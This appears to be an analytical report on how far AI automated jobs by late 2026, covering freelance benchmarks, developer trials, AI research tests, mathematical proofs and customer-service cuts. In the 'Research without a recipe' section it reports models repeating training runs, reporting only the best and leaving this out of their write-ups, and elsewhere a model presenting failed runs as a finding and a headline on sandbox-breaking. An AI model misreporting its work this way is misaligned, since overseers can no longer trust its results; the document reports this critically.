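- *Unpredictable demand.* A customer calls about a bug and turns out to have a serious problem with the account, so the company can't decide in advance whether AI or a person should answer.
- *Spillovers.* A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- *Measurement.* If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be hard to tell who caused an error.

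In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Garicano (2025) reports in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that both radiologists' wages and demand for their work have since reached record levels. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Garicano said radiologists spend only 30% of their time looking at scans.

Pay also depends on which tasks AI removes. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work in both occupations, such as arithmetic and spotting discrepancies, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson argue that automation can leave either the more expert or the less expert part of a job. Fewer people are qualified to do the expert part,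 so they can earn more if it remains, even if employers need fewer of them. If the easier part remains, more people can do the job and pay falls.

### What freelance clients ask for

Bundles of tasks change quickly on freelance marketplaces, because clients write a new description for every project. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). The study uses both companies' data to compare what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask freelancers to do.

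Content writing looks like a case of ChatGPT directly replacing freelancers. It made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork job posts, and posts for it had fallen more than twice as fast as posts overall. Animation and video work is much rarer in ChatGPT, and its share of the market grew by about a third. In 43 of 63 categories of work, the share of job posts fell where people often use ChatGPT for that work or rose where they seldom do. The other 20 showed the opposite.

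Chin and colleagues also looked at posts in which clients wanted AI skills or tools, or someone to improve AI's output. Fixed budgets were 52% higher in these posts than in others, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects were larger rather than better paid. The projects combined only slightly more tasks, 3.35 on average against 3.19, but the combinations were more unusual. Task pairs that clients seldom requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in the others.

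This is good evidence that clients are combining tasks in new ways. It is weaker evidence that AI creates more work for freelancers, because clients who mention AI may already have had bigger projects in mind. The study can show which work remains on the market but not how much has left, because a client who now writes product descriptions with ChatGPT leaves no post to count.

### What would tip partial automation into replacement

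The theories of bottlenecks and bundles explain why workers can keep their jobs after AI takes over many of their tasks, but they don't show that this will last.

Gupta and Kumar argue that the need to coordinate tasks no longer protects jobs from AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A paralegal's job might have survived because somebody had to decide which clause to research first and when to revise the memo, but an agent can make those decisions itself. In their bookkeeping example, agents close the monthly accounts at 80% of a person's quality, and one reviewer catches the errors of fifty agents. If each agent does one bookkeeper's work, 49 of 50 jobs disappear even though the work still needs a human reviewer.

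The example's ratio of one reviewer to fifty agents is optimistic. If 80% quality means that a fifth of the work needs redoing, fifty agents would create enough rework to occupy ten bookkeepers. One reviewer could handle it only if correcting work were ten times faster than doing it. But even with ten reviewers, 40 of the 50 jobs would be lost.

Their numerical forecast is less persuasive. Gupta and Kumar score 236 occupations and predict that 93% will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The scores depend on adoption rates that they chose and on a search for keywords such as "negotiate" in task descriptions, which they admit misses many interpersonal tasks. They list judges among the highly exposed occupations, although a judge's authority comes from law. Even these occupations score at most 0.47, well below the paper's threshold of 0.65 for high risk.

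Companies also have more reason to automate the last task than the first. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each earn $100,000, and automating any one task costs $10 million. If the job has twenty equally long tasks, automating the first saves at most $500,000 a year, so the investment takes at least twenty years to pay back. If rising demand has kept all 100 workers busy on the one task that remains, automating it saves $10 million a year. Imas concludes that jobs with few distinct tasks, such as truck driving, are the most vulnerable. A commenter on the article predicted that people in complicated office jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

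*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which doing a task generates data that AI can later use to learn it. When tasks depend strongly on one another, the economy needs people to do more of the bottleneck tasks that AI can't yet do, and their work produces the data for automating those tasks. Wages therefore rise at first but eventually stagnate. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, the same dependence between tasks raises the value of human work, and the bottleneck remains because the machine's abilities are fixed. Both models imply that human work becomes more valuable in the short run, but Farboodi and colleagues let AI's abilities grow with experience, so the bottleneck can eventually be automated.

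Farboodi and colleagues also find that the last stage of automation is slow. Without growth in capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly, because labour remains the cheaper way to do some of them. Fully automating an economy could therefore take a very long time, though any one occupation in it might be automated quickly.

Garicano sets out three conditions that must all hold before less skilled workers become redundant across an economy. AI must be able to work without any step that requires a human. There must be more computing power than valuable problems to use it on. And it must be expensive to turn messy needs into new, well-defined problems for AI, since otherwise companies would keep creating new work and computing power would stay scarce. If every problem still needs a person for judgement, accountability or a physical act, Garicano's model has no unemployment.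 This result holds only if the human part takes a substantial amount of time. If the only human part were a legally required one-minute signature, a few people could sign for a whole profession.

Better AI models only partly help to meet the first condition, because autonomy also depends on regulators, insurers and customers. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises Garicano as warning that unbundling threatens workers more than automation does. If coordination became cheap enough, companies could split even strong bundles, and workers would be left with little of their old jobs.

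### How junior workers can lose out first

An experienced worker's job can be safe because it is a strong bundle, even as the people who used to do part of the work lose their jobs. Imagine a small accounting firm where one partner talks to clients and signs the accounts, and four juniors prepare drafts. Once AI can prepare the drafts, the partner checks AI's work instead of the juniors'. The firm no longer needs the juniors, although AI can't do the partner's job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds the same possibility in a formal model, where protecting a top job can eliminate the less expert role beneath it.

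In experiments with simple tasks, AI usually helps inexperienced workers most. Yet *AI and jobs*, a review of the research (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), reports that US companies adopting AI reduced their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. Part of the explanation is that a tool that makes a novice nearly as good as an expert can also make the novice unnecessary, especially if some of the gains came from novices pasting in AI's answers unchanged, as the review suggests.

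The American figures may partly reflect the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, though Garicano warned Mounk that economists still disagree about this. In Denmark, the effects were smaller than 1%. The difference is hard to attribute to AI's abilities, since Danish companies could buy much the same systems.

Fewer junior jobs could eventually affect senior ones too. The partner learned to judge accounts by preparing them for years. If the firm stops hiring juniors, it will save four salaries now and have nobody to promote when the partner retires. It could then hire from a competitor that still trains people, or try to automate the partner's job sooner than it would have chosen to.

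## How much of software engineering and research AI can do

By late 2026 AI could build a working prototype of an operating system and prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Yet developers who used AI were releasing only modestly more software, and OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind their newest models.

Results on set tasks show what AI can do under test conditions. Measurements at work show how much it helps the people who use it, and employment data show whether employers need fewer of those workers.

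### Real freelance projects

LEAP's scenarios use freelance jobs to measure progress in software. The closest test is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from real commissions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including software development, architecture and video animation. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

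The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That looks close to the slow scenario's "half of all freelance jobs", but the 240 projects average 25 hours of professional work each, while the slow scenario concerns jobs of about eight hours. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate was no higher on shorter projects. AI still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but it finished some coding in a few minutes that takes people hours. AI is therefore probably better at the software projects than its overall score suggests,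 although that score doesn't show by how much.

A score of 41.3% also doesn't show how dependable AI is. AI could get roughly that score by always succeeding at the same 41 projects in every hundred, which would put it close to the slow scenario's threshold. It could also get it by having a 41% chance of success on every project, which would leave it far short of the threshold because a client couldn't safely hand over any of them.

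Cost is less of a problem. The professionals earned more than $140,000 for the 240 projects, or about $580 each, and the evaluators capped Fable 5's computing costs at $150 a project. That is well within LEAP's limit if AI may cost as much as the professional's full fee. If AI may cost only what the professional would earn in the time the AI takes, $150 covers about six and a half hours of the professional's work, so an agent that spent it all in one hour would be too expensive.

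The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had tuned to match people's verdicts on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. A client who buys software and can judge only how the screens look faces the same risk.

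Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained.

AI has completed some far larger projects. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build an operating-system prototype with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. The model also helped rewrite a software service in another programming language, after which the service started about 26 times faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

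These projects go well beyond the five-day jobs in LEAP's moderate scenario. But a company chose to publish these successes, and a client would want to know how many similar attempts failed. A prototype is also far from an operating system that a hospital could rely on.

### Whether developers work faster with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

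The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current AI, because most participants used Claude models that were already several generations old by late 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed remains relevant, because much of the evidence that AI helps at work comes from asking people how much faster they are, and these developers thought they were faster when they were slower.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

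In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust these numbers. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Pay was also lower, at $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers who did take part held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

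For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others, it saves her two and a half hours, or 25%. But if she keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. If three agents each spend the same hour finishing a task that used to take an hour, every task still appears to take an hour, although the developer has done three times as much. METR concluded that AI from late 2025 probably sped developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. That seems right, but we can't tell from the trial whether the true time saving was 20% or 60%.

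### From more code to more software

Code is useful to customers only after somebody has checked, tested and released it. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. When developers used agents that write code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program, rose by 65%, and software releases rose by 20%.

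If these increases apply to the same developers, the average pull request became about five times as long (8.41 / 1.65 ≈ 5.1), which leaves more code to review in each one. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because good programmers sometimes improve a program by deleting code. The 20% rise in releases is a better measure of what reached users, though some releases contain much more than others.

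*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern inside companies, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with those at firms that had not yet adopted it. Both coding assistants and more independent agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise in proportion.

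With agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the changes back for revision. So AI's code often wasn't acceptable as submitted, regardless of its score on automated tests. Tests check whether a program gives the right answer in the cases the test writers anticipated. Reviewers also consider whether colleagues will understand the code in two years and whether it repeats something the program already does.

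The clinic-software engineer's week shows how review can use up the time that AI saves. She used to spend 16 hours writing code and eight reviewing her colleagues' code. With AI, she writes her own code in four hours, but her colleagues also use AI, and reviewing their code now takes her 16 hours. She saves four hours overall, so her 40-hour week is only 10% shorter, although she writes code four times as fast.

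Better AI could shrink this bottleneck by writing code that needs fewer corrections and by doing more of the review. AI is already good at finding some of the problems reviewers look for. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, found 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in a test. But finding a flaw is easier to automate than deciding whether a feature should exist, so this progress won't remove all of the reviewer's work.

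Employment at the 718 firms did not change in proportion to coding productivity either. This is consistent with programmers writing code faster while their employers still need them for the rest of the job, but it doesn't show that every group of programmers is safe. The 13% drop in hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds at American companies that adopted AI is not specific to software, but a review bottleneck could also reduce hiring of young programmers. Junior developers mostly write routine code, which senior developers review. If the senior developers already have more AI-written code than they can read, their team has little reason to hire a junior who will give them more.

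### Which of the software thresholds AI has met

AI has probably reached the slow scenario in software. In November 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours and, on a rough estimate, an 80% horizon of five to seven hours. On METR's curve, that means they succeed in about three-quarters of attempts at eight-hour tasks. Some of those successes are luck, but when METR examined GPT-5 on tasks near that model's own horizon, it either always or never completed about two-thirds of them. If a third of eight-hour tasks still give mixed results and AI completes those half the time, then it completes about 58% of all eight-hour tasks every time, which is more than the half that the scenario requires. This estimate holds only if freelance jobs are about as hard as METR's tasks, and many are messier.

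AI has not reached the moderate scenario, in which it does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks is well short of that, regardless of what its largest projects look like. The rapid scenario is even further away, because it requires AI to match the best freelancer in every speciality. In 59% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional the client had hired, and presumably few of those professionals were the best in the world.

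The index's headline score doesn't separate software from the other fields or show how often AI would succeed if it tried the same project ten times. With those two figures, readers could judge the slow scenario directly instead of inferring it from time horizons.

### Everyday research work

Much research work isn't discovery, such as running pilot experiments, analysing data and making charts. Epoch AI tested AI models on this work by giving them tasks from its own office and grading the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

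Someone at Epoch AI would have had to revise or reject each of these pieces of work. The models also tended to miss the harder requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but a supervisor would be more worried about the conclusion than about the limit.

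Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI performs in a working research organisation. It reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, and that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%, up from 13% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the broader categories.

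| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The low figure for code is evidence against the idea that AI has mastered programming and struggles only with other work. Code for running models at scale has to work with a large existing system, and a small mistake can be expensive. Monitoring a training run is more a matter of watching measurements and reporting problems.

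Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. Such changes could double the success rate even if agents never got better. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks make up 26% of the work in March, the overall success rate is 23%. If people learn what agents are good at and easy tasks make up 72% of the work by October, the rate is 46%. The bias could also go the other way, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work. METR's time horizons rose quickly over the same months on tasks that METR chose, so real improvement probably explains a good part of the change.

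In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide what to release, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

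The name "intern" is reasonable if it suggests someone who needs supervision. At the time of the announcement, people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would have to do much of what the intern's supervisor does now.

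### How much AI helps researchers, and who has the ideas

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers surveyed preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Both trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that AI is already worth more to these researchers than some kinds of human help.

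Estimates of how much AI speeds up this work are less reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR's researchers considered this very weak evidence, and they estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

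METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports an experiment that didn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This pilot tested only one task, and it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model adds to a person working alone. But it suggests that better models still make a large difference to people who already have good ones.

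Faster work still depends on someone having an idea worth trying. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea, though AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the same researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

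Infobae also reports that researchers working on later training and safety monitoring said people had still come up with all the ideas they named. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste", meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. Two model releases are too few to show whether AI's share of the ideas is growing, but if it is, it started from roughly zero.

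The effect on research jobs is mixed so far. At OpenAI, agents now do much of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do for one another, and the Free Press Journal reports that one team closed its human-staffed support sessions. But OpenAI also hired more people for safety research, where documented working time rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing staff moved there. The company has changed how it uses people rather than replacing them, although a company that wasn't growing fast might have dismissed some of them.

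### Research without a recipe

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI could run a research project by itself. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent something that people had only recently invented. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, because neither AI had seen the human-written paper that presents it. Each AI got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. It had to come up with an idea, build it, run experiments and interpret the results.

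Neither came close to matching the human paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for training time, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Most of Sol's method also seemed to come from earlier work. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. Training has some randomness, so a useless method will occasionally score well. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol left them out entirely. A human researcher using either model would have had to check everything,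 which takes away much of the benefit of delegating.

Newer models did better, but the improvement is disappointing because GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying the human paper's method, and that paper was probably in its training data. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. If a model already has the method and still can't fully reproduce the result, a lack of ideas can't be its only problem.

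Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less specific kind of project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished submissions to a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

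Two papers are a small sample, and people who have just spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. Leading conferences also reject most human-written papers. Still, the failure is informative because the agents had no trouble with the programming. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results. An agent can do well on all of those and still be unable to identify which experiment would answer the question.

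### What the 2026 proofs change

In mathematics, by contrast, AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported in September 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe moving fluids. This problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the seven Millennium Prize problems, so AI solved or helped to solve two of the seven within three months.

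AI's share of the credit varies by result. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, when, he said, "Claude far outpaced me" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). It is hard to say whether either would have succeeded without the other.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is clearer. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

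*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a method for solving 3-SAT puzzles in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, $n$. This refuted the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input, and OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in the same month. If the exponent were $\sqrt{n}$, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$. That is still far too many for any computer, but computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold.

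AI has produced new results in theoretical physics too. A calculation about black holes in very small model universes had been open since 2003 because it was too laborious to finish. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own and found that the black holes form abruptly as such a universe heats up, as researchers had already shown for large model universes. The model also found the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity. Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was difficult but wasn't a discovery, because about 1,000 agents translated an existing proof into a form that a computer can check.

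AI refuted a central hypothesis of computer science in the same month that Epoch AI reported that AI had failed to invent a training method. The results differed partly because the companies used internal models that were probably stronger than Sol and Fable 5. Companies also announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they don't, whereas Epoch AI chose its problem in advance.

The kind of feedback also matters. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so a model can find its mistakes quickly and cheaply, and repeated attempts won't make a false proof pass. A training experiment takes hours and costs money, and its results are noisy. The model must judge whether a small improvement is real, and Sol and Fable 5 got this wrong. If this explanation is right, success in mathematics will carry over fastest to fields with reliable, inexpensive checks, and more slowly to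 medicine or materials science, where checking a result may require a two-year trial.

The slow scenario already underestimates AI progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In that scenario, AI only rarely finds a new and workable solution to a hard problem, and human-run labs make nearly all the breakthroughs. The second part is still literally true, because people run OpenAI and Anthropic and chose to apply their models to these problems. But the scenario describes AI in those labs as cleaning data and editing prose, not finding the central algorithm of a major theorem. The proofs are much weaker evidence about the rest of science, where nobody has counted what share of breakthroughs AI makes.

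### Which of the research thresholds AI has met

| Scenario | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Likely, given AI's other abilities, but the tests by OpenAI and Epoch AI don't measure it |
| Slow | New solutions to hard problems only rarely | Exceeded in mathematics |
| Moderate | Automated labs make quick, incremental advances with human assistants | Not met in AI research, where people still direct the work; unmeasured in physical laboratories |
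| Rapid | Automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months | Met for a few mathematical problems, but not for research in general |

A panelist could defend the rapid label for research by pointing to mathematics, or the slow label by pointing to chemistry. The rapid label is hard to defend for AI research, the best-documented case, because finishing a year's work in a week would require a 52-fold speedup, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twofold.

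## How much of customer service, novel writing and physical work AI can do

Computers can check proofs easily and reliably, but they have no comparable way to check whether a customer is satisfied, a novel is worth reading or a robot has gripped a glass gently enough. If AI's recent gains depend on such checks, those gains should carry over slowly to customer service, novel writing and physical work.

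### AI that helps support agents

The best-known field study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), examined an AI assistant that helped human agents rather than replacing them. The study followed 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents remained responsible for the conversation. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

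With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because during outages they were still more productive than before they had it.

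*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI could disrupt the work of top performers. The assistant improved conversations with customers but didn't solve more of their problems.

AI that only assists support staff can still reduce the number of jobs. If staff resolve 15% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer hours of their work. It could therefore cut a tenth of its support staff even if its AI can't answer any customer alone.

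### AI that answers customers itself

Alibaba has also tested an AI agent that handles whole chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 support workers on Taobao, the company's shopping site. Some workers supervised the AI agent while it handled standard enquiries, and took over when it got stuck. The others answered every chat themselves.

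Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the AI agent to handle. It took on 11,069 of these and resolved 35% without a person, which suggests it could resolve about 2% of all chats alone. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this figure is now mostly of historical interest.

Chats that the AI agent finished alone were 65% shorter than comparable chats with a human agent, and the customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But they rated these chats almost 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues think the AI agent's way of talking probably explains the lower ratings, since the agent seemed to solve problems about as well as people did.

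Customers fared worst when a person stepped in only after the monitoring software had detected their frustration. These chats took 41% longer than comparable human ones, and the share of customers who contacted customer service again rose by six percentage points. The workers also put less effort into these chats, perhaps because they thought it was too late to help. A company that keeps workers only to handle the AI's failures may therefore get worse work from them than before.

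The same workers were 1.8% faster on the chats the AI agent couldn't take and got slightly higher ratings on them, because they switched between conversations less often. For Taobao as a whole, the experiment produced faster service of about the same quality.

### What companies count as resolved

Some companies now report far higher figures than Taobao's 2%. AI handles 90% of enquiries at London's Heathrow Airport and 96% at Anthropic, according to Mynavi News' *生成AIでカスタマーサービス職の人員削減進む、2030年に半減予測も* (2026). But AI can handle an enquiry without resolving it, and most enquiries are not complaints. Telling a traveller which terminal to go to is much easier than helping one whose suitcase is missing.

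Companies also use measures that don't show whether the customer got help. *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026), a press release, gives a "self-service deflection rate" of 72% for one company's AI agent. Deflection usually means that the customer didn't go on to contact a human agent, either because they got an answer or because they gave up.

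In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000 enquiries and passes 280 to human staff. Of the other 720 customers, 150 come back within a week with the same problem, and another 120 give up.

| What the company counts | Enquiries | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No human agent took part | 720 | 72% |
| No human agent, and the customer didn't come back within a week | 570 | 57% |
| The chatbot solved the problem | 450 | 45% |

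The slow scenario requires AI to resolve "most complaints". This chatbot resolves most enquiries by the first two measures but not by the third.

Comparing AI with perfect service would be unfair, though. In the Taobao data, where people handled nearly all the chats, 43% led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. A company that publishes its chatbot's resolution rate should also publish the rate for its human agents, using the same definition.

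### Has any company replaced nearly all its agents?

Dukaan, an Indian start-up, came closest when its chief executive replaced 90% of the support team with chatbots. The Independent Singapore's *Here's what would happen if you impose AI in your business* reports that the time to resolve a query fell from over two hours to a few minutes, and support costs fell by about 85%. These are the company's own figures, and a small company with one product probably gets a narrower range of questions than a bank.

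Larger companies have made smaller cuts. Microsoft reduced its customer service workforce, including contractors, from about 50,000 to 40,000 over several years, and Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026). An assistant like the one in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could explain a 13% cut, which is more than Uber's but less than Microsoft's. Microsoft says AI saves it about $750 million a year in customer service, but people there still handle the more complex problems. The software company Salesforce went further and cut about half of its customer service team, according to Money.bg's *Технологичният гигант, който нае 0 (нула) инженери за цяла година*.

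The home security company Brinks Home also halved its call-centre staff, from about 800 to 400, without layoffs. It moved people to other departments and did not replace those who left. Mynavi News reports that calls had fallen to about a third of their old level, so a proportional cut would have left only about 270 people. The smaller cut would be expected if AI took the easy calls and left the long ones.

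Cuts like these don't always result from AI. Hyatt cut about 30% of its US guest-service staff in June 2025 while it was automating simple requests, but said the two were unrelated. Forecasts are also easy to misread. Mynavi News reports that the research company Forrester expects 49% of customer service jobs to disappear by 2030. The Los Angeles Times reports the estimate as almost half of roles being "impacted", which could include jobs that change but still exist.

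### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a company that automated too much. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million enquiries in its first month in 2024, about two-thirds of the total, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026). Klarna compared this with the work of 700 full-time agents. But customers with complicated problems became less satisfied, and in 2025 the company began hiring human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later admitted that it had sacrificed quality to save money.

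Klarna kept the assistant for routine enquiries, however. Its total workforce has fallen from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. The reversal is good evidence that Klarna's AI couldn't do the whole job in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026.

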